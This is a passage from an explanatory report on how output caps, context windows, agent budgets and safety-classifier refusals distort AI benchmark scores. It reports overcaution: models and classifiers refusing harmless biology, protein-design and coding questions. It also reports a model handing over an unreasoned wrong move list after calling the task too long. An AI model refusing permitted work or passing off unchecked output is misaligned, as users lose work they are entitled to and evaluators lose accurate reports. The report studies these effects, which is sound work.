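For Tower of Hanoi, the effect of the cap is a matter of arithmetic. If a model writes each move with t tokens, one complete list for n disks takes

t × (2^n − 1) tokens.

A move in the requested format is three numbers with brackets and commas, such as [3, 0, 2]. The table is based on an assumed 10 tokens per move, except for the last column, which is the whole 64,000-token budget divided by the number of moves.

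| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Budget per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 504 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 251 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 63 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 31 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 16 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 8 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 2 |

A single list of moves fits within the token limit for 12 disks but not for 13. If the model writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer, as the prompt encourages, both copies fit only up to 11 disks. If each move took only 5 tokens, a single list would fit for 13 disks but not for 14.

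Accuracy collapsed at 7 or 8 disks, where writing out the solution once takes only 2% to 4% of the output limit.

Opus and Lawsen put the limit much lower. The version of their reply dated 10 June 2025 assumes that the model repeats the full sequence at every step, which gives 5 × (2^n − 1)² tokens. They conclude that the budget runs out at 7 or 8 disks, where accuracy fell. But their formula gives 80,645 tokens for 7 disks, which would make the limit 6. The prompt also did not ask for a new list after every move, and DeepSeek-R1 solved some of the 8-disk puzzles, for which the formula gives 325,125 tokens. A revised version of the reply assumes 10 tokens per move without the repetition, puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the collapse came well before that point.

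The objection does hold for the largest puzzles. At 13 disks and above, the full list of moves does not fit in a 64,000-token response, so a score of zero was certain. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised paper.

### Errors long before the limit

Shojaee and colleagues replied to critics that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. At 10 tokens per move, that is no more than about 1,000 tokens into the list. A cap on output length can't cause an illegal move that early, because it only cuts off the end of the list.

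The length of the task may still have had an indirect effect. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a manual solution would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves that it had not reasoned about. This would explain both the early errors and the shorter reasoning. Chan thinks the model showed good judgement, since a person would also write a script.

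For scoring purposes, such a response is closer to a refusal than to a failed attempt. It is also based on a misjudgement, at least under the Apple settings, because the 9-disk list needs only about 5,000 tokens. But Chan saw this behaviour in one model and only from 9 disks upwards, so it doesn't explain the failures at 7 and 8 disks.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous one had reached. In ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, the method still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

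No single answer in this test was long, so the output cap can't have caused the failures. The researchers attribute them to the puzzle's structural complexity. But their design can't separate that from a simpler cause, the number of correct moves needed in a row. An 8-disk solution still needed at least 255, however many requests the model received.

### Small errors over many moves

A model with a small, constant chance of error on each move will also fail abruptly as Tower of Hanoi grows, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving an n-disk puzzle without an error is p raised to the power 2^n − 1. With p = 0.99, that is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and less than 1% for 9. Accuracy appears to collapse even though the model is just as reliable on each move with 9 disks as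 with 5.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real models poorly, because errors at different points in a response are related. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. For a task of length c, their formula for accuracy is

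a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is a small noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. When q is 2, this reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Taking r as one in ten thousand for illustration, accuracy is almost 100% at 31 moves, 92% at 63, 46% at 127 and 14% at 255.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Tower of Hanoi by keeping the puzzle at 10 disks and varying only how many of the opening moves the model had to list. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and they supplied a rule that determines every move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as the list grew, and it followed the predicted curve. They conclude that accumulated errors cause the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning.

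A good fit does not prove the mechanism, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The design is still the most informative of those described here, because it varies the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle and the method the same. *LEAD* (2026) takes a related approach. It supplies the best strategy and requires the model to write the position after each move, which makes it possible to tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

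Models normally choose each token partly at random, and critics had suggested that this randomness spoils long lists. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple responded by switching it off for DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This result counts against random token choice as the main cause, but it is compatible with accumulated error, because inaccuracies in attention would remain with the randomness off.

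### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to later models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. It again found high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp drops, often of more than 50%, once puzzles passed a size that varied by task.

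They argue that the accuracy of a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But the formula they give for independent errors predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes.

The models' context windows ranged from 128,000 to about 1 million tokens, but a model with a large window can still have a lower cap on output. The Tower of Hanoi checker fails a list of moves if it includes an illegal move or if the moves are all legal but end too early. Utsho and colleagues also count reasoning that ends prematurely as a reasoning failure. Readers therefore can't tell from their accuracy figures alone whether a list was cut off or wrong.

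Developers have since replaced these models too, and later results have weakened the broader claim about barriers to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple paper appeared. Olympiad proofs require far more insight than Tower of Hanoi but far fewer exact steps, so the medals don't conflict with the puzzle scores.

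The output cap guarantees scores of zero on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks, and it may have contributed to the failures at 12. At 9 to 11 disks, some responses may have failed because the model did not write out the full list of moves, even though it would have fit. Accumulated error is the best-supported explanation for the drop at 7 and 8 disks, which the cap does not explain. The cap also does not explain the failures on 11-move River Crossing puzzles, where the difficulty is finding any legal sequence of moves.

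## Context windows that fill up in long prompts and agent runs

A context window has to hold the prompt and the response together. If the window holds W tokens, the prompt takes up P and the evaluator reserves O for the response, the request fits only if

P + O ≤ W.

*Context Windows*, a guide to the models hosted by the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists what counts towards the context window limit: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), every earlier message, uploaded documents, web search results and the response itself. A model with an 8,192-token window and a 6,000-token prompt can respond with at most 2,192 tokens, even if its output cap is higher.

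### What software does with a request that does not fit

Some software rejects prompts that are too long for the context window. The AI company Cohere's service first tries to shorten the prompt, then returns a "Too Many Tokens" error if it is still too long (*How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*).

Other software accepts the prompt but cuts the response off when the context window fills. A forum answer in *Output truncated without reason* explains that vLLM, a program for running open models, can do this even when the output cap is high. The stop reason is then "length", the same as for a response that reached the cap, so an evaluator might raise the cap, which would not help. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, lists a separate stop reason, contextLengthReached, for its "stop at limit" setting.

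The remaining option is to drop part of the prompt, and programs differ in which part they drop. According to *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, vLLM has an optional setting that keeps only the last k tokens, which drops the start of the prompt. One model connector in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, also removes text from the start, and its default limit is only 2,048 tokens. LM Studio can either drop past messages with a rolling window or keep the system prompt and the first user message and cut the middle. In its automatic mode, Cohere ranks chunks of the supplied documents by relevance and drops the least relevant first.

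Raising the output cap can cut text from the prompt. When the open-source lm-evaluation-harness runs models through vLLM, it calculates the room for the prompt as the window size minus the output cap, according to a bug report by Ali-Elganzory. If the cap is as large as the window, no room is left for the prompt and the run crashes. A slightly smaller cap could be worse, because the run could continue with only the last few lines of each question. For example, a cap of 8,000 tokens in an 8,192-token window leaves 192 tokens for the prompt. A fix by Ali-Elganzory (2026) lowers the output cap instead of cutting the prompt, with a margin of 16 tokens, and logs a warning.

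### Text that disappears without an error

| What the software does | What the harness receives | How the item is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the request | an error | left out, or 0 if the harness stores an empty answer |
| Shortens the response | unfinished text and a stop reason for a limit | 0, unless the answer came early |
| Drops part of the prompt | a complete answer and the stop reason "finished" | right or wrong, like any other answer |

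Dropped text is the hardest of these failures to notice because nothing in the reply looks unusual. Suppose a benchmark item is a 10,000-token contract followed by a question about the notice period, which is on the first page. A server with a 4,000-token window keeps only the end of the contract and the question. The model replies that the contract gives no notice period, and the scorer marks the answer wrong. The harness log still contains the whole contract because it records what the harness sent, not what the server kept. Rerunning the item produces the same mistake. If the answers to other items are near the end of their documents, the model gets those right, and the overall score makes the model look poor at reading long texts.

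Ollama, another program for running models locally, makes this easy to do by accident. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default window depends on the computer's graphics memory. It is 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Two evaluators using the same model, harness and prompts on different computers could therefore have default windows that differ by a factor of 64. Ollama advises at least 64,000 tokens for agents and coding tools. By contrast, llama.cpp takes the window size from the model unless the user changes it, according to a manual page hosted by Debian.

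When a prompt exceeds the context window, Ollama returns no error. According to FAUN.dev's tutorial *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the rest fit, keeping system messages where it can, and records this only in a log line that is hidden at the default log level. Ollama's *api* (2025) documents one setting that controls this dropping and another that determines whether the server shifts the history or returns an error when the window fills up.

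Setting a larger window in the harness may not be enough. According to a reply in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a support thread for the document-search program RAGFlow, Ollama can keep using its default of 4,096 tokens even after a user enters 8,192 in RAGFlow. The workaround is to create a copy of the model in Ollama with the larger window built in.

Few-shot tests are especially likely to overflow the context window because they put several solved examples before each question. In *Fix MMLU 5-shot evaluation in evaluator*, joellidin reported that vLLM was cutting the prompts of a five-example version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and that the project could not get valid scores for its latest models. Cutting a prompt from the start removes the instructions and examples but leaves the question, so the model still answers, perhaps in a form that the extractor can't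 read.

An evaluator can detect when a server silently drops part of a prompt by counting the prompt's tokens before sending it and comparing that number with the prompt token count returned with the reply, which Ollama and most other services provide. If the prompts get longer but the reported count stays the same, the server is cutting them.

### A benchmark that sets overflow aside

Some evaluators check for overflow and remove the affected items from the score. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) did this in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, which tested sixteen open models. Each prompt contained rules such as "if X then Y", with random strings in place of X and Y, and the model had to answer True, False or Indeterminate. In the first part, the model had to follow a chain of 1 to 128 rules. In the second, it had to follow a four-rule chain hidden among up to 128 irrelevant rules. In the third,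 one premise contradicted the chain, and only Indeterminate counted as correct.

The researchers labelled a trial CONTEXT_LIMIT if the prompt exceeded the window and LENGTH_LIMIT if the response reached the output cap. They excluded both from accuracy and reported them separately, arguing that counting them as failures would confuse the model's ability with the hardware it ran on. A finished response with no readable answer still counted as wrong. There were two of these, both from deepseek-r1:14b.

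A model's "breaking point" was the shortest chain at which its accuracy on valid trials fell below 95%. Islam and colleagues record no breaking point for gpt-oss:20b because they excluded trials that reached the output cap. At 128 rules, the model got all 18 valid trials right, and the other two reached the cap. Counting those two as wrong would have lowered its accuracy to 90% and made 128 its breaking point. Counting unreadable answers as wrong made less difference. deepseek-r1:14b scored 85% at 128 rules, and excluding its unreadable answer would have raised that to 89%, still below the threshold.

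The result for phi-4-reasoning-plus is based on far less evidence. The researchers ran the model on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and set both the context window and the output cap to 8,192 tokens. Any prompt uses some of the window, so the model could never produce that many tokens of output. On the longest chains, only 3 of its 20 trials were valid, and it answered all 3 correctly for a perfect score. The Wilson method, which Islam and colleagues use throughout, gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 100% for 3 out of 3. One wrong answer would have lowered the score to 67% and given the model a breaking point.

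On a larger card with a 32,768-token window and an output cap of 8,192 tokens, the same model scored 95% at 128 rules. The perfect score was thus roughly right, and much closer than the 15% from dividing 3 correct answers by all 20 trials. The two machines ran different software, so the window may not be the only cause of the difference.

Excluding invalid trials distorted the results on contradictions more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 71% on 7 valid trials with the small window and 47.5% on 40 with the large window. All 7 had the contradiction at the start of the prompt, where the large-window version also scored higher than it did overall, so part of the gap comes from which trials were excluded. Chance could account for much of the rest.

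In these trials, all 20 prompts with the contradiction at the end received the CONTEXT_LIMIT label, although each contained only a handful of short rules, far fewer than 8,192 tokens. Either the model's reasoning filled the window or something else triggered the label. When the output cap equals the window size, the window always fills before the response reaches the cap, so a long response can look like an overlong prompt.

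The benchmark's main finding does not depend on any of this. Most models followed long chains almost perfectly, and the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, scored at or near zero on contradictions with essentially no overflow. Those low scores call for caution less because of token limits than because the models' prompts did not tell them to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict.

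### How an agent uses up its limits

An agent can run into the same limits even if its first prompt is short. After each step, the harness adds the model's message and the tool's output to the history, then sends the whole history back to the model for the next step. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds s, the history after k steps has p + ks tokens, all of which must fit in the context window.

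Many evaluators also set a token budget for the whole run, and it fills much faster, because some harnesses count the full history again at every step. The input tokens after k steps then add up to

kp + s·k(k − 1)/2.

If an agent run starts with a 2,000-token prompt and each step adds 1,500 tokens, the history reaches 77,000 tokens after 50 steps, and the run has used 1.9 million tokens in total. After 100 steps, the history has roughly doubled to 152,000 tokens, while the total has quadrupled to 7.6 million. A budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out on the 57th step, while the history was still well within a 128,000-token context window.

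Evaluators may also set a time limit and cap the number of messages or turns. A run ends at the first limit it reaches, so raising one limit may only let the run continue until it reaches another.

Two budgets of 5 million tokens may allow very different amounts of work, depending on how the harness counts tokens. *Agent in a Bottle*, a study of agents working to a fixed budget, counts output at double the normal rate and text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call at a tenth of the normal rate. Re-sent history therefore uses much less of the budget.

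### A larger budget that barely helped

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested how much the token budget matters for agents that attempt hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, called Model E and Model F. The tasks were 40 professional-level challenges from Cybench and 79 from Intercode that proved much easier. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The agents made ten attempts at each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the researchers also tried a limit of 5 million.

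They recorded the outcome and token use of each attempt, then used these records to simulate limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens instead of doing a new run for each smaller limit. An attempt counted as a success at a simulated limit only if it had actually succeeded and had used no more tokens than that limit.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench attempts that hit the limit | about 81% | 19% |
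| Intercode: how often attempts hit the limit | about 22% | about 4% |

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, and in the simulations both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks. The 81% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that Model E needed more tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively, and the transcripts support this. In 28.9% of its attempts, Model E called the same tool with identical arguments at least three times in a row, and in 55.3% it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

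Model F hit the limit less often largely because it gave up sooner, abandoning about 40% of its failed attempts in the baseline runs. It also solved fewer Intercode tasks than Model E (56.5% against 67.5% in one set of runs), so hitting the limit less often does not indicate a stronger agent.

An agent's environment also affects how quickly it uses up a budget. When the researchers removed the tool for running Python code but still mentioned it in the instructions, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Both usually found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line. An evaluator who finds many exhausted budgets should check for missing tools or broken files before blaming the model or the limit.

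Seah and colleagues recommend trying several token limits in advance with a comparable model and choosing one past the point of diminishing returns. A million tokens was enough for Models E and F, but the researchers warn that stronger models may make good use of tokens that these two wasted. The same limit may therefore be too low for an agent that can work productively for much longer.

### A message cap that changed the ranking

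Doubling a different limit, the number of messages allowed per run, had a much larger effect in Gumus (2026), *EvidenceAgentBench*. The benchmark asks agents 65 clinical questions taken from recent Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The agent searches two databases and submits an answer, which a judge model scores from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. Each run could contain at most 40 messages.

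When agents could find the review, only 11 of 780 runs reached the cap. In a harder version that hid the reviews, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Runs with an answer, of 40 | Mean score, all runs | Mean score, answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nemotron-3.5-super | 39 | 0.570 | 0.584 |
| qwen3.8 | 31 | 0.434 | 0.560 |
| muse-glimmer | 27 | 0.432 | 0.640 |
| ornith-1.5 | 20 | 0.320 | 0.621 |

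Counting all runs, nemotron-3.5-super is well ahead and ornith-1.5 is last. Counting only answered runs, the four models are close together, and both muse-glimmer and ornith-1.5 are ahead of nemotron-3.5-super. The agents that ran out of context kept rewording their searches instead of reading and answering. The typical unanswered run made 22 searches but opened abstracts only three times. At least 99.5% of the search queries in these runs were distinct, so the agents were not repeating themselves as Model E did.

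In eight of the unanswered runs, the judge also misclassified the agent's last unfinished line as a deflection and applied the penalty for refusing to answer.

Gumus then reran three of the agents with a cap of 80 messages on the 24 questions where any agent had reached the original cap. This required raising the token limit from 400,000 to 3 million, because the harness counts the whole history at every turn, and the context window from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens. The longest conversation grew to about 69,000 tokens by Gumus's estimate, which would have overflowed the original window.

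The mean score rose from 0.275 to 0.569 for muse-glimmer and from 0.113 to 0.400 for ornith-1.5. For qwen3.8 it rose only from 0.379 to 0.451, which could be chance. Gumus did not rerun nemotron-3.5-super, which had scored 0.562 on the same questions with a cap of 40 messages. To reach a similar score, muse-glimmer needed twice that cap. For this reason, Gumus does not present the original ranking as a property of the models.

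Part of the improvement probably came from having a second try, because 15 of the 42 runs by these three agents that had hit the 40-message cap finished within 40 messages when Gumus reran them. Another 20 finished with more than 40, and 7 hit the new cap. A software update between the two sets of runs had also changed how the models chose their words. To isolate the effect of the cap, an evaluator would need to rerun the same questions at both the old and new caps.

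### When managing the budget is part of the task

It is fair to count running out of budget as a failure when the limit is part of the task and the agent knows about it. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind. The agent is given millions of unlabelled items, such as product listings or documents that may be AI-written, and must label them all within 5 million tokens and ten hours. Labelling them one by one would take far more than that, so the agent must build a more efficient method, for example by training a small model. With an unlimited budget it would not need such a method, and the benchmark would no longer test whether it can build one.

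Agents could check their remaining tokens at any time, and the instructions warned that the harness would stop them at the limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the limit, eight of them without having delivered the required output. Four of those eight were GPT 5.6 Sol runs. In one run, that model's reasoning summary refers to monitoring the budget, and the model then launched a script that made thousands of paid calls and soon used up the rest of it.

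Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without stopping the agents when they exceeded it. Some runs scored much higher. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was better than its score when it judged documents one at a time. On the same task, GPT 5.6 Sol went from 0.500, the score for delivering nothing, to 0.800. But when rating how well products match a search, GPT 5.6 Sol still reached only about 49% of its one-at-a-time score.

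The cut-off explained little of the poor results across the benchmark. Before the reruns, 48 of the 60 runs did clearly worse than the same model working one item at a time, and afterwards 47 did. Most agents had stopped on their own with poor solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, opened the input file with a tool that displayed only the first 49 lines and a notice that more followed. It overlooked the notice, concluded that there were 49 items, labelled those and finished with almost 4.95 million tokens unused.

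At the other extreme, the logic-chain test had a small context window because of the graphics card. Following a chain of rules involves no budgeting, so excluding the affected trials makes sense in a study of logic. But someone who plans to run phi-4-reasoning-plus on an 8 GB card with those settings would want to know that it finished only 3 of the 20 longest problems.

The 40-message cap in the clinical test falls between these cases. Doctors using such an agent would have no reason to set the limit at 40, so an unanswered question is a poor measure of how well the agent would weigh the evidence if it had more time. But nemotron-3.5-super answered 39 of 40 questions under the same cap, which suggests that 40 messages were usually enough for an agent that stopped searching in time. The unanswered runs therefore reflect both an arbitrary limit and a weakness in deciding when to answer.

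If an agent does not know its token limit, an evaluator can use one set of long runs to estimate scores at every smaller budget, as in the joint exercise. If the agent knows the limit, the evaluator has to run each budget separately, because the agent may search less and answer sooner with 500,000 tokens than with 5 million.

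## What sets off a refusal on a harmless question

A refusal depends on what the prompt or response contains, while a token limit depends only on the response's length. Refusals can therefore sharply lower a model's biology score without affecting its mathematics score. The model can refuse a harmless question because of its training, or a safety classifier can block the response before it begins or partway through.

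### What each kind of refusal returns

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests by showing them suitable replies and rewarding the replies that people prefer. According to *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), this training often makes models also decline harmless requests that contain words typical of dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that check requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's output. They block clearly harmful biology and "dual-use" biology, which has beneficial and harmful applications. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so the classifiers also block some requests that are very likely harmless.

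At launch in June 2026, this margin was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all biology. Anthropic chose this over delaying the model for weeks or months to build a more precise classifier, so many of the false alarms were a known consequence of the design.

| Source of the refusal | Text returned | Stop reason | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | a written refusal | finished | none |
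| A classifier, before any output | none | refused | no output tokens, and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber" |
| A classifier, during the response | often an unfinished response | refused | some output tokens, and usually a category |

The two classifier rows are based on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which covers its recent models. The server reports both kinds of block as successful requests, and in a batch job it marks the refused item "succeeded", so an evaluator who checks only for errors will miss them. When a classifier interrupts a streamed response, the evaluator is left with the text that had already arrived, which in Anthropic's example is just "Hello". Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial text.

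Users of Anthropic's apps may not notice a refusal, because the system passes the blocked request to a less capable model. When Fable 5 launched, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An evaluator who sends requests directly to the model gets only the refusal unless they have switched this fallback on.

### Alarming words in innocent questions

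The classic example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. "Kill" also appears in many requests that a model should refuse, so a model that relies too heavily on the word will refuse the programmer's question too.

Yuan and colleagues collected 340 harmless questions in 12 groups and marked the words likely to cause a refusal. The questions include how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights and how to deliver a knockout punch in boxing. The researchers read the replies themselves and found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the questions, Llama-3.3 5.4%, and DeepSeek-Coder, a model for programming, about 21%.

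An alarming word did not always cause a refusal, and a question without one could still trigger a refusal. All four models in the study answered every question in the group asking for definitions and facts, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. But DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. It seems to have reacted to the request for private details without taking into account that the characters are not real.

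Refusal rates alone can't show that a marked word caused a refusal, since the rest of the question might have caused it. Yuan and colleagues therefore also use methods that estimate how much each word influenced the reply.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a much larger test set, *OR-Bench*, by using software to rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones that models might still refuse. They produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories and tested 32 models. They also included 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise look ideal. Test sets like this are useful for comparing models, but their designers picked questions that invite refusals, so their refusal rates don't predict how many refusals an ordinary benchmark will get.

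### Biology as a subject

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how refusals depend on subject matter. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each with three alternative targets. The "benign" target was a human protein with no safety flags, the "borderline" target came from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the "dual-use" target was a toxin or came from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they sent all 141 prompts to each of 19 models five times and used other language models to classify the replies.

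The strict refusal rate is the share of replies that decline outright or deflect to a different or narrower task. It ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
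| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The benign column is the clearest measure of false alarms because it covers routine research questions about human proteins. Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of these questions. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models refused more.

The three versions of a task differ mainly in their target, so the rise in refusals from benign to dual-use shows that the target matters, but not whether its subject or its wording triggers the refusals. One dual-use prompt, for example, describes its target as a "toxin" and a "select agent" (the official US term for a tightly controlled organism or toxin), so a simple keyword filter could have caught it. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this explanation without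 rewording the prompts.

The Claude models' refusals depended on the type of task as well as the organism. Even when the targets were human proteins, the four models together refused 10.1% of tasks on predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of tasks on designing enzymes. For borderline targets, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and every request of any other type.

#### Model or filter?

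Weidener and colleagues argue that a model's access path matters more than its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the access path is everything a company puts around them, including filters. After adjusting for task type and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small number of models, runs from 5.7 to 78. This confirms a large difference between providers but doesn't show whether the weights or the filters cause it, because a provider supplies both.

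The researchers look for the trigger in the reasons recorded for the refusals. Of 2,223 refusals from Claude models, 2,218 had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case judgement. But the researchers' rule automatically assigned that code to replies that a provider's filter had blocked, which may partly explain why the codes are so uniform.

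They also repeated 36 prompts on five models with four other system prompts. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three models. This stability could come from a filter that ignores the system prompt, but it could also be a ceiling effect. The other models changed most when the system prompt told them to refuse if in doubt, and the Claude models were already refusing every borderline and dual-use prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, but this 20-point range shrinks to 6.7 points in the overall rate because the other two tiers stayed at 100%.

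Stronger evidence comes from a separate check with 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Every refusal from a Claude model came back as filtered content, not as text the model had written. The filter was clearly active, but the check doesn't show what the models would have written without it.

A better test would run the same weights with different filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a suitable pair, since Axios reported that they share one underlying model and that Anthropic would lift some of the safeguards for Mythos 5. If the two refused different questions, the safeguards would be the obvious cause.

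Comparing versions of one company's model is less informative. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and 21 of those prompts were benign. No prompt changed in the other direction. Either new training or a broader filter could explain the change.

### School biology and a small control test

Soon after Fable 5's launch, an unsigned web page called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reported a test using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The model was asked to reply with only a letter.

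| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked which of three senses is based on chemicals.

Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 questions through the same software, so neither the software nor the questions alone can explain why Fable 5 was blocked. The two models differ in both weights and safeguards, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, returned an error about the company's usage policy in place of a reply, which suggests that the safeguards caused the blocks. That explanation also fits Anthropic's account of a classifier that blocked nearly all biology at launch.

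A harness that runs through Claude Code might drop a blocked question, while one that sends questions directly to Anthropic's server would probably score it zero.

The test has only 15 questions per subject, too few for fine comparisons between subjects. The page emphasizes that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if both subjects were equally likely to trigger a block. Biology, virology, chemistry and medicine had 43 blocks in 60 questions, while mathematics, philosophy and econometrics had none in 45, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

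The rates are for the classifier as it was before Anthropic narrowed it in August. In September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with low volumes of false alarms. Those volumes cover its whole service, where biology may be a small share of requests, so they are little guide to the rate on a biology benchmark.

### Spaces, phrasing and requests for reasoning

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran into refusals while looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text. The prompts gave Claude Fable 5.1 the start of a sentence, such as "I ate" followed by a long number, and asked it to complete the sentence with one of four listed fruits. A classifier refused many of these prompts under the category "cyber", which Anthropic uses for requests that could help someone develop malware or break into computers.

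| Number in the prompt | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| 40 digits without spaces | 0 of 2,304 |
| The same 40 digits with spaces | 3,875 of 8,840 (43.8%) |
| Another 40-digit number with spaces | 847 of 2,304 (36.8%) |
| 28 digits with spaces | 3,400 of 7,104 (47.9%) |
| 25 digits with spaces | 6 of 4,608 (0.1%) |

The first two rows differ in more than spacing. The spaced prompts also included an instruction to write the digits together in the answer, and the run without spaces left out "I gathered" and "I harvested", the two openings that drew the most refusals. The other runs suggest that neither difference is the whole explanation. The classifier still refused more than a third of the requests in the run with another 40-digit number, which left out the same two openings. The 25-digit run included the extra instruction and had almost no refusals.

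It is unclear why three more digits raised the refusal rate from 0.1% to 47.9%. The particular digits also seem to matter, because another 28-digit number led to refusals 96% of the time.

Phrasing also affected whether the classifier refused. In a two-line version, it refused all 8 trial prompts that mentioned "the digit 7 written twelve times in a row" but none of the 936 that asked for "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7".

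These comparisons are good evidence that surface form can trigger a refusal, because the requests are harmless and mean almost the same thing. They can't show which feature the classifier reacts to, since a refusal returns only a category and a generic explanation. Desyatirikov thinks the classifier acted on the prompt rather than the response, because the expected answers were the same with and without spaces, but calls this an indication, not proof.

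The refusals also undermined the study's watermark test, which depended on comparing final digits, because they were more than twice as common for some digits as for others. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that uneven refusals would make the result inconclusive, and reported it that way.

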